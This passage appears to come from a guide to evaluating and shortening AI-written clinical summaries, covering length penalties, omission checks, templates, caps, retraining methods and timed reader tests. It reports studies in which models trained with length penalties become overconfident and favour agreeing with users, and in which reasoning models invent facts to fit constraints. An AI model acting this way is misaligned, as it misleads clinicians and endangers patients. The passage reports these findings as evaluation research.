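A penalty of 3 points per 100 words only makes length roughly neutral, and the three versions score almost the same. To account for reading time, the hospital needs a higher penalty. It could set one by asking clinicians what content they would give up for a shorter text. If they would do without an optional item worth 2 points to save 40 words, or about ten seconds, the penalty should be 5 points per 100 words, and the shortest version scores highest.

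Operators handling alarms would probably set a much higher penalty for length. If they would give up 10 points' worth of explanation to save 20 words, the penalty is 50 points per 100 words, about ten times the rate for HealthBench Hard. People are not very good at judging this trade-off in the abstract, so it helps to show them two real versions of a document and ask which they would rather receive.

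The fitted slope can also mislead, because an instruction to write more changes the content as well as the length, and some of the points gained may be for facts that readers need. A straight line also fits well only if every extra word adds the same amount to the score. In the example, the first 150 extra words add 6 points and the next 150 add only 3, which suggests that most of the useful material came early. An evaluator should look at the individual data points before relying on the slope.

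Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether a single output can score below zero. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reports results on HealthBench Professional, adjusts every grade, takes the average and limits only that average to the allowed range. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum of zero for each answer, so an answer that has reached zero can keep growing without losing more points. The first approach is better for detecting occasional enormous outputs, which may irritate readers most. However, a few of them can dominate the average, so it is worth looking at the longest outputs separately.

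### Expert rating scales

Experts can also rate length directly. PDSQI-9 adapts the PDQI-9, the instrument used to compare AI scribes with clinicians, to summaries of patient records written by language models. Its items include succinctness as well as accuracy and thoroughness. Evaluators usually average the items:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the rating on item $i$ and $k$ is the number of items.

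Unlike a character count, a rater's score can reflect whether a long paragraph is useful or a short one is vague. A scale like this also doesn't require a shortest sufficient version of each document. It suits a pilot with a few dozen documents, and can show whether one group of readers finds them wordier than another does, as in the rehabilitation study.

The average score is a poor basis for approving a summary. On a nine-item scale scored out of five, dropping from 5 to 2 on thoroughness because of an omitted drug allergy lowers the average by a third of a point, the same as dropping from 5 to 2 on succinctness. The evaluator should report those two items separately and set a minimum for each.

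Raters also need the source record. Without it, they may give full marks for both thoroughness and succinctness to a summary that omits the patient's allergy. Even with the record, an expert who has ten quiet minutes for each summary may tolerate more length than a colleague on a ward round.

### Checking for omissions

None of these measures detects missing content, so evaluators should also check outputs against a list of required facts. Before seeing any output, at least two experts should read each source record and list the facts the intended reader needs, noting where each appears in the record. They should also mark the facts whose omission could cause serious harm. For a patient summary, these might be an allergy, a blood thinner and a test result nobody has acted on. For an incident update, they might be who is affected and what staff must not do.

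*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed experimentally that a serious omission can be scored as a minor one under ordinary rubrics, which is why a separate list matters.

Zhao and colleagues use a stricter rule for serious errors. If an answer contains any of the critical errors on the list for that case, it scores zero, however good the rest is. Their critical errors include some omissions, such as leaving out a required calculation. Combined with a local charge for length, the rule becomes

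$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a critical fact is missing or wrong} \\ s - c\,\max(0,\; L - L_0) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, a model can't recover the points for a missing allergy by being brief.

The results also show why a test needs a list of facts to include as well as a list of errors to avoid. On real laboratory reports, the ten models avoided an average of 95.5% of the possible penalties for critical errors, but earned only 16% of the points for recommending what to do next. A test that checked only for errors would have rated these answers as nearly perfect. Some of the missing recommendations may have been debatable, since the criteria followed mostly Chinese guidelines and the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the report.

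Checking every fact by hand is slow because 100 records with 20 facts each require 2,000 judgements per system. A model judge can make most of them if the evaluator first compares it with experts. Zhao and colleagues did this for 1,296 judgements on one model's answers. Their judge scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues, so the judge was about as reliable as a physician overall.

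For critical errors, however, the judge scored 0.906 and the physicians averaged 0.930. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the judge may still be weaker on these errors, where a mistake matters most. People should therefore check the critical facts themselves. With three critical facts per record, that takes 300 judgements instead of 2,000.

The evaluator should report the number of critical omissions separately, because a few of them barely lower the average, even under the strict rule. If a system averages 80 points on 98 summaries and gets zero on two others, its overall average is 78.4. A competing system that omits nothing critical but writes somewhat longer summaries could easily score lower.

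Finding no critical omissions in 100 records is only modest reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 300 records, the limit falls to 1%. At a hospital that produces 200 summaries a day, a 1% rate would mean that two patients a day had a critical fact missing from their summaries.

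## Ways to shorten the output, and what each can break

Once an evaluator can measure length and omissions together, an organisation can try five main ways to shorten a system's output. From simplest to most involved, they are telling the model to be brief, giving it a fixed template, imposing a hard cap on length, having a model cut the draft in a second pass, and retraining the model. Most hospitals and law firms can do the first four themselves, but retraining usually requires the developer.

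### Asking for a shorter answer

A length instruction costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. A number works better than "be concise" because software can check it. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists exact and fairly low word counts, such as 10 or 50, among the instructions that work. In *BeLLMan* (2025), larger models generally came closer to the requested length when summarising research papers, and adding "exactly" helped the one model tested with it.

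Models often exceed the length limits they are given. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* added a word limit to 802 everyday prompts, setting each limit at the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49% of its answers, Claude 3 Opus in 37% and Llama 3 70B in 10%.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models length limits and targets from 16 to 8,192 words and scored them out of 100. Nineteen models scored above 90 when told to write "at most" a certain length, but 23 scored below 60 when asked for an exact length. An answer about 26% too long or 10% too short would score 60. Half of the limits were 512 words or more, and ordinary answers are often shorter than that, which may partly explain why the "at most" results look much better than GPT-4 Turbo's 49%.

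Two of their findings suggest that models may struggle to meet length targets when summarising patient records. Models missed the target by more in summaries than in other tasks, and scores fell by 13.6 points as the source text grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words. Zhang and colleagues think models miss length targets partly because they can't tell how many words they have written. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tries to fix this by giving the model feedback on its length as it writes, and *LARFT* (2026) trains models on 8,732 requests with stated lengths.

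The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. In *The Instruction Gap* (2026), GPT-5 broke instructions of various kinds 660 times, about half as often as the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. But a model can still break a rule it is able to repeat. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 75% or 99% of long conversations where the user applied pressure, depending on which model judged them. Those rules were about the content of ideas rather than length, but counting the words is still a more reliable way to check a word limit than asking the model whether it followed the limit.

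### Whether brevity makes answers less accurate

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) evaluated 17 models with *Phare*, a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, and found that the models' behaviour was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, reports that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models more likely to state falsehoods, and that resistance to hallucination fell by 20% in the worst cases.

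Dora suggests that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. For example, if someone asks about the terms of a treaty that never existed, the model should explain the mistake rather than invent a term or two. This is plausible, but "No such treaty exists" is also short, so a lack of room can't fully explain why a model would invent terms.

By contrast, *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a 50-word limit on article summaries reduced the share that model judges rated inaccurate from 7.2% to 5.0%. The test with the limit left out one of the six models, which may account for some of the improvement. Shorter summaries also contain fewer statements that could be wrong. The judges rated only accuracy, so a summary that left out the main point could still pass.

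*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested models on 1,485 problems and found that large models did worse than small ones on about 8% of them. Making the large models answer briefly raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points, apparently on those problems. Some of that gain might have appeared on any retest, because the large models had already done badly on these problems.

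The results are compatible if the effect depends on the task. Phare's questions often required the model to notice and correct a false assumption from memory, whereas a summariser is given the source and mostly needs to avoid adding to it. Most documents in this reference are closer to summaries. A chatbot that answers patients' questions has a task closer to Phare's, so its developer should be more cautious about telling it to be brief.

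Summaries carry a different risk because they can drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated conclusions too broadly in 26 to 73% of cases. For example, a model might turn "reduced pain in adults under 65 over six weeks" into "reduces pain". The paper did not test whether an instruction to be brief makes this worse, but it easily could, since cutting qualifications saves words. An evaluator should therefore include essential qualifications in the list of required facts, so that a summary saying "stop the drug" fails when the original says "stop the drug if potassium rises".

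### Fixed templates

A template gives the model headings or slots in a fixed order, sometimes with a length limit for each. An incident update might have one sentence each for who is affected, what staff should do and when the next update will come. Readers learn where to look, and software can detect an empty slot.

A model that writes something under every heading may pad the text or, worse, invent facts. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for computer science papers published only in journals, although much of the field publishes at conferences. Models without a reasoning stage tended to break the rule and keep the facts right. Reasoning models broke it less often, but in 11 to 13% of cases they changed real facts to fit, for example by giving a conference paper a fabricated journal. They also invented entire papers more often. A compulsory heading such as "Date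 of last tetanus vaccination" may similarly lead a model to invent a date.

A template should let the model write "not recorded" or omit the heading when the record lacks the information. To test this, an evaluator can delete one piece of information from each of 50 records and count how often the model fills the slot anyway.

A model filling in a template may also omit an important fact that has no slot. For example, a patient's refusal of blood transfusions may not fit under "Diagnosis", "Treatment" or "Follow-up". Ordinary cases won't reveal this problem, so the test records should include some unusual ones. A short slot for anything else that could change a decision would help, although models may also fill it with padding.

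### Hard caps

A hard cap is a length limit that software enforces. The crudest kind stops the model after a set number of tokens. This guarantees a maximum length, but if the model was writing a longer document, the end is lost. If a 450-word discharge summary ends with the follow-up plan, a 150-word cap removes the plan and keeps two paragraphs of history. The failure is easy to detect when the text stops mid-sentence, but harder when it stops at the end of a sentence.

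A better version counts the words and asks the model to try again if there are too many. If a model exceeds the limit 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, only about 6% of documents will still be too long after three attempts. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because complicated cases will keep exceeding the limit. The software should send those to a person, since repeated attempts could eventually produce a document that fits only by omitting something.

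Applying the same length limit to every case does the most harm on difficult ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models, one trained with a 4,000-token limit and one trained by the ordinary method. The limit lowered the score on a hard mathematics competition from 41.0 to 32.5, but on an easier test only from 87.2 to 86.5. It applied to the model's working steps rather than to a finished document, so the effect on clinical summaries could be larger or smaller.

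### A second pass that cuts

Here a model writes a full draft, and then the same model or another one shortens it. The main advantage is that an evaluator can compare the two versions to see what was lost. If an allergy appears in the draft but not in the final text, the second pass removed it; if it appears in neither, the first pass omitted it. An instruction to be brief produces only one text, so an evaluator can't tell these errors apart.

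The second pass should have the source record and the list of facts that must be kept. With only the draft, it can't restore facts the draft omitted, and it may treat an unfamiliar detail as unimportant. Rewriting can also change the meaning, as when "pulmonary embolism is unlikely but not excluded" becomes "pulmonary embolism not excluded".

A developer can reduce that danger by allowing the second pass only to delete whole sentences. Software can then confirm that every remaining sentence appeared in the draft, so the second pass can't add new statements. Deletion can still mislead, for example by removing the sentence that explains when a treatment should stop. It also leaves wordy sentences as they are, and these made up nearly half of the excess in the padded payment update.

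The extra step adds cost and delay, which rule it out for some alerts, but a few more seconds hardly matter for a discharge summary. Keeping the long draft for a while would let reviewers see where the model was unusually wordy and may have been guessing.

### Retraining with a length penalty

Retraining changes what the model writes by default, so nobody has to repeat an instruction. One approach is to teach it to obey length limits, which *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* does by adding limits to existing preference pairs. If raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one, adding "use 150 words or less" to the prompt makes the 120-word answer the winner. Models trained by DPO on pairs with and without limits broke fewer limits and won more comparisons than existing models.

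Another approach subtracts a charge for length from the reward:

$$r - \lambda \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\lambda$ is the price of each token. Li and colleagues explain why this can go wrong. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), writes several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all the answers to a hard question are equally bad, the only difference left is length, so training reinforces the shortest bad answer. In their experiments, every value of $\lambda$ they tried led to rapid shortening and worse performance.

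Their alternative, called GR3, multiplies the reward instead:

$$r \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the answers to that prompt, so harder questions are allowed longer answers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value they chose, and an average of 400 tokens, cutting a good answer with a reward of 0.9 from 400 tokens to 100 raises its adjusted reward by 0.15 if its quality doesn't change. The same cut to a bad answer with a reward of 0.1 adds less than 0.02. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward instead would give both answers the same bonus for the cut.

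Li and colleagues compared the two training methods on two chat models, using Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks that a model judge scores.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
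| Qwen3-8B | None added | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. GR3 raised the score as much while leaving the length almost unchanged, so most of its improvement came from reinforcement learning itself.

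GR3 kept the answers from getting longer but didn't make them shorter than they were at the start. At three-quarters of a word per token, 1,178 tokens is nearly 900 words, far too long for a busy clinician. Li and colleagues reported only scores and token counts for the chat tests, so the results can't show whether the answers became more confident or lost important warnings. They advise watching for excessive shortening where safety depends on complete reasoning.

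### When a length penalty causes another fault

A penalty on length can push training towards a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give this effect its name and demonstrate it in a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it for 600 steps with GRPO on the reward

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

and set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8. At 8, each extra 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. They trained four models at each value, starting from different random seeds, and tested them on new questions.

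| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

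With a length penalty of $\lambda = 8$, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, which saved about six seconds of reading. Accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points, yet the models' stated confidence rose slightly and became a worse guide to which answers were right. The models trained without a penalty showed none of this damage, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems.

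The mechanism likely involves hedging. Reward models tend to favour confident answers, as Fein and colleagues found, and hedges use up tokens, so a length penalty gives the model a second reason to drop them. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Most of the overconfidence also came from the fall in accuracy, since stated confidence rose by only four points. A lack of room is unlikely to explain that fall, because a trivia answer is only a few words long.

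The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at $\lambda = 4$ were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. GR3's chat experiments used the same reward model, so the resulting models are worth testing for overconfidence.

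### Why tests on a fixed set of answers can miss this

Developers often check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of previously collected answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

In their proof's example, answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each measured on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds up all three, although only quality matters. The developer corrects it by removing length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the fixed set, the three features are unrelated.

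The model that the developer is about to train may write differently. In its own answers, let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between length and confidence, and $\rho_q$ the correlation between length and quality. Confidence and quality remain unrelated to each other. The formula for the fully trained assistant given earlier then implies that average confidence is $(1+\rho_c)/\beta$ under the original reward and $1/\beta$ under the corrected one. The same calculation works for quality, so the correction causes these changes:

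$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_c}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_q}{\beta}$$

Four starting models are enough to produce four different outcomes.

| $\rho_c$ | $\rho_q$ | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Falls | Falls slightly | Bias substitution |
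| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

The fixed set, the reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so every score based on them is also the same. Any shift in confidence counts as a side effect in this example. If the starting model's shorter answers were more confident, $\rho_c$ would be negative and confidence would rise, as it did in the experiment.

Researchers can directly measure how the correction changes quality and confidence by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the averages for new answers from each. This requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and it detects only the side effects they choose to measure.

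The proof shows that fixed-set scores can't guarantee success, but they may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with how well optimising against the model worked.

They also found the problem in practice when they tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across a pooled set of answers, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model has to compare, the correlation's average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When one of the corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

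None of the 30 published methods in the survey had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another problem. With five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, and one of these five was developed by some of the researchers who did the survey. Twelve others improved the quality of new answers, but their developers didn't track the side effects they needed to. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured the quality of new answers.

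### A before-and-after checklist

Whichever method an organisation uses, it should run the old and new systems on the same records and compare their outputs. A developer who retrains a model should repeat the training with several seeds, since results at $\lambda = 8$ varied considerably between runs.

Agreement with the user belongs on the list, although it didn't change clearly in that experiment. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict in which other readers thought they were at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length might favour agreement. Dora also reports that models were up to 15% worse at correcting false claims when the user sounded certain.

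| What to compare | How to measure it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the words in every output and read the longest ones | The average falls, but some outputs are still enormous |
| Omissions | Check each output against the list of required facts and qualifications | A critical fact has disappeared |
| Accuracy | Check statements against the source, and ask open questions with known answers | More errors per 100 statements, or fewer correct answers |
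| Stated confidence | Ask for a probability with each answer, or mark where the text hedges, and compare this with what was correct | Confidence holds steady or rises while accuracy falls |
| Agreement with the user | Put a false claim in the request, once tentatively and once with certainty | The new system accepts more false claims |

For a patient summary, the last test could be a request to summarise "this admission for pneumonia" when the record describes heart failure. A system constrained to be brief may repeat the wrong diagnosis because correcting it takes another sentence.

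## Testing with readers and deciding whether to deploy

A summary can pass all the text checks described so far, with every critical fact present and little padding, and a doctor in a hurry may still overlook an allergy it lists. To find out how often that happens, an evaluator has to give the text to the people who will use it and see what they decide.

Published evaluations seldom compare AI-written text with human-written text. *Beyond Time Saved* reviewed six studies of AI scribes in real use. Five measured efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction, and none reported a structured comparison of AI-written notes with human ones.

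### What readers prefer

The easiest way to test with readers is to show them two versions of a document and ask which is better. Developers ask raters the same question during preference training, and the answers have the same weakness in both cases because nobody has to make a decision under time pressure. If developers have already trained a model to win such comparisons, another win mostly shows that the training worked.

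In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) had language models summarise hospital admission notes at three lengths. Two clinicians then compared pairs of summaries without knowing how the models had produced them. They preferred the longest version (262 words on average) to the shortest (87 words) in nine of 12 comparisons for clinical relevance, and in nine of 12 for usefulness in making decisions. They split six to six on which version contained fewer invented facts.

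With only twelve comparisons, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur by chance about 15% of the time. But *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) also found that longer summaries tended to get higher ratings for completeness and helpfulness, though they were no more faithful to the source. Neither result shows that the raters were wrong, because a longer summary often does contain more.

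### What a prediction model can show

Boll and colleagues also measured how much information the shorter summaries had lost. They trained three language models to predict whether a patient had heart failure, using either the full admission note or one of the summaries, and tested them on 9,815 further cases.

The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with heart failure than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

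| Text | Average words | Reduction in length | AUROC | Loss in AUROC | Pairs of patients ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | | 0.938 | | 6.2% |
| Longest summary | 262 | 36% | 0.927 | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| Middle summary | 195 | 53% | 0.921 | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| Shortest summary | 87 | 79% | 0.900 | 4.0% | 10.0% |

(The paper's abstract describes the shortest summaries as about 20 times smaller than the notes, but its own word counts make them about five times smaller.)

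The models ranked 10.0% of pairs wrongly with the shortest summaries, up from 6.2% with the full notes. The last column gives this error rate, which is one minus the AUROC. The 4.0% loss in AUROC makes the change look smaller, partly because the scale effectively starts at 0.5. Much of the increase in errors came from one of the three models, Phi-4, whose AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.873. The other two lost only 0.018 and 0.028.

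A test like this is useful for screening because it can cover thousands of records before a clinician has to review any, and a large drop in the score would be a clear warning that the summaries had lost something important. A small drop is much weaker evidence of safety, because the test covers only one diagnosis. Heart failure leaves many traces in a note, such as breathlessness, swollen legs and diuretics, so a model can miss one and still rely on the others, but an allergy may appear only once. The prompts for the shorter summaries instructed the summarizing model to mention allergies only if clinically relevant, and ongoing medicines only if they had recently changed. A summary could omit a penicillin allergy without affecting the heart failure score.

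The prediction models also process every word of a summary, whether it has 87 words or 412. Making a summary easier to read doesn't improve their predictions, as it might for a person who would otherwise run out of time or skip to the end. The experiment therefore measures some of the harm from shortening a text but none of the benefit.

### Longer explanations and unearned confidence

Length can also change how much readers trust a text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to difficult questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. In the main experiment on length, 179 people saw answers in three forms:

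- a long explanation, which was what the model wrote without any instruction about length (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model)
- a short explanation (24 to 34 words)
- the answer and a statement of how sure the model was, with no explanation (9 words)

Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

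The participants were members of the public, and the researchers chose questions that most of them couldn't answer without help. A cardiologist reading about heart failure would surely do better than 0.54. The models are also old. Still, the result is a good reason to record readers' confidence in any test, since a longer text could make them more confident in a wrong decision.

A few words of well-founded doubt are worth keeping in even the shortest version. Steyvers and colleagues found that opening an explanation with "I am not sure" greatly lowered people's confidence. When they selected the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right.

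### A timed test with physicians

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues ran a test much closer to the one an evaluator needs. Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients with heart failure and answered 19 questions about each patient's history. For some patients they had only the ordinary record, and for others they also had an AI summary.

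The physicians took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, also not a clear difference. Yet all eight said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven expected them to save time.

The physicians may be right that the summary saves time. The analysis used only 59 patient reviews, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a range for the true effect from a minute lost to nearly three minutes saved. Physicians who relied on the summary for more of the questions also finished sooner, but easy cases might explain both. As with AI scribes, the physicians' enthusiasm is weak evidence of time saved.

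Verma and colleagues found that some physicians were consistently faster than others, and that all of them tended to speed up with practice, from an average of 12.5 minutes on the first case to 8.6 on the last. If everyone had used the ordinary record first and the summary second, practice would have made the summary appear to save several minutes. The researchers avoided this by alternating the two.

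### Designing a reader test

Suppose a hospital wants to test AI-written discharge summaries on the GPs who will receive them.

1. Choose a decision that the text is supposed to support and that has a known right answer. Here, a GP sees the patient a week after discharge and decides which medicines to continue.
2. Recruit people who do that job, including some who are new to it, and give them only as much time as they would normally have, perhaps two minutes.
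3. Plant one critical fact in each patient's record, such as that the hospital stopped ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because of kidney damage.
4. Prepare three texts for each patient: the model's usual summary, a shortened version, and whatever the GP receives now. Each GP should see each patient only once, and each text should appear equally often and at every point in the running order.
5. Ask for the decision, then record how long it took, whether it was correct, whether the GP missed the planted fact, and how confident the GP was on a scale from 0 to 100.

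The question has to be about the decision. "Did the summary mention ramipril?" would tell the GP what to look for.

The time limit matters just as much. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb simulated primary care records, and the slowest reading took 20 minutes. GPs can't spend that long reading in a ten-minute appointment, so a test without a time limit would mostly measure how well they do with more time than they have in practice.

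The main comparison should use the summaries exactly as each system wrote them. If a system leaves out the planted fact and the GP doesn't find it elsewhere, that counts as a miss. A smaller extra set of edited summaries can show why GPs miss the fact. The evaluator puts it in the first few lines of the summary, near the end, or only in the full record. If GPs mostly miss facts near the end, moving those facts to the top may help as much as cutting the text.

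The "nowhere" cases test whether anyone notices missing information. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that missing information is the main problem with AI summaries of notes and is harder to detect than invented information. *CARE* (2026) measured detection by having clinicians read a source document beside its summary and highlight important sentences the summary had left out. The researchers recorded the time taken and the share of true omissions found. There were only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and they knew they were looking for omissions. A GP who isn't looking for any would probably find fewer.

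The extra set also helps to explain the main result. If a system omits a share $q$ of critical facts, readers fail to recover a share $u$ of those, and they overlook a share $v$ of the facts that are present, then the total share missed is

$$qu + (1-q)v$$

Suppose a long summary omits 1% of critical facts and a short one omits 3%, and readers fail to recover 80% of the omitted facts in both cases. If readers overlook 6% of the facts present in the long summary and 3% of those in the short one, they miss 6.7% of critical facts in total with the long summary and 5.3% with the short one. The short summary is then safer, even though it omits three times as many facts. But if readers overlook 5% of the facts in the short summary instead of 3%, its total rises to 7.3% and the long one is safer. The main reason to test with readers is that counting omissions or words can't determine which summary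 is safer.

Readers should also have some time to get used to the system, because people who trust a tool may check it less. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

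A discharge summary doesn't usually suggest a rating, so its errors may be less persuasive. The experiment also had far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. That could make the results look too bad, or too good, since people who rarely see errors may stop checking for them.

### How many readings the test needs

The hospital mainly wants to know that the new summaries don't make GPs miss many more critical facts. Call one GP's decision about one patient a reading. If GPs now miss the critical fact in a share $p$ of readings, and the hospital would tolerate a rise of up to $d$, the number of readings needed for each version is roughly

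$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of approving a bad system, so that summaries that raised misses by $d$ would pass only 2.5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the test's power, so that an equally safe system would pass 80% of the time. If 5% of facts are missed now and the tolerated rise is 3 percentage points, the test needs about 830 readings per version.

| Tolerated rise in missed facts | Readings per version if the new text is equally safe | Readings per version if the new text cuts misses from 5% to 3% |
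|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,460 | 670 |
| 2 points | 1,860 | 380 |
| 3 points | 830 | 240 |
| 5 points | 300 | 120 |

The 3 points are only an illustration. At a hospital that sends out 200 summaries a day, each with one critical fact, a rise of that size would mean six more missed facts a day. That might be acceptable if the facts were follow-up appointments that someone else will arrange anyway, but not if they were severe allergies.

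Repeated readings by the same person add less information than readings by different people, because a careless reader tends to be careless throughout. If each GP reads $m$ summaries of a single version, the required number of readings rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With 20 summaries per GP and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 1,620 readings per version, or 81 GPs. Giving every GP a mixture of versions, as in the design above, cancels out some of the differences between people and should bring the number down. The test also needs many different patients, since 830 readings of one record would reveal a lot about that record and little about the system.

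Few hospitals could do this alone, but several could share one test, or a supplier could pay independent researchers to run it. A test with 100 readings per version is still worth doing, but it can reliably rule out only a rise of about 9 points. It would show if GPs found a summary impossible to use, but could easily miss that a summary was slightly dangerous.

### A rule for deciding

The hospital should check missed facts first. The new summaries pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase in missed facts is below the tolerated increase. If they pass, the hospital should then look at time.

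Suppose GPs miss the critical fact in 42 of 830 independent readings with current practice and 46 of 830 with the new summaries. The estimated rise is 0.5 percentage points and the interval goes up to 2.6, so the new summaries pass a 3-point limit. With 54 misses, the estimated rise would be 1.4 points and the interval would go up to 3.7. The new summaries would then fail because the test couldn't rule out a rise of more than 3 points, even though the best estimate is well below that.

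If the summaries pass, the hospital can ask whether they save enough time to justify using them. If both the usual and the shortened versions pass, it can choose the faster one. It shouldn't combine time and missed facts into one score, because a large time saving could then improve the score even if missed facts increased.

Approval should also be delayed if readers become more confident without making more correct decisions, or if the current system performs poorly. If GPs already miss 15% of critical facts, a new summary that is no worse is hardly safe, and the hospital needs to fix the problem whichever text it uses.

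If a test fails, the evaluator can move critical facts to the top or change the template, then test again with new cases and preferably new readers. Repeating the same test until something passes would defeat its purpose.

### How the test changes with the document

The same approach works for other documents, with different readers, decisions and time limits. The limits below are examples, which an evaluator should replace after watching people at work.

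| Document | Reader and decision | Time limit | Example of a critical fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | A GP decides which medicines to continue | 2 minutes | The hospital stopped a drug because of kidney damage |
| Appeal brief | A court's law clerk lists the issues the judges must decide | 1 hour | An argument that could win the appeal by itself |
| Incident update | A support worker tells a caller what to do | 30 seconds | Customers should not retry a payment |
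| Alert | A plant operator chooses an action | 15 seconds | Which valve to close |

For a discharge summary, the rule can stay as it is. The hospital should count the time saved by everyone who reads the summary, including pharmacists and community nurses.

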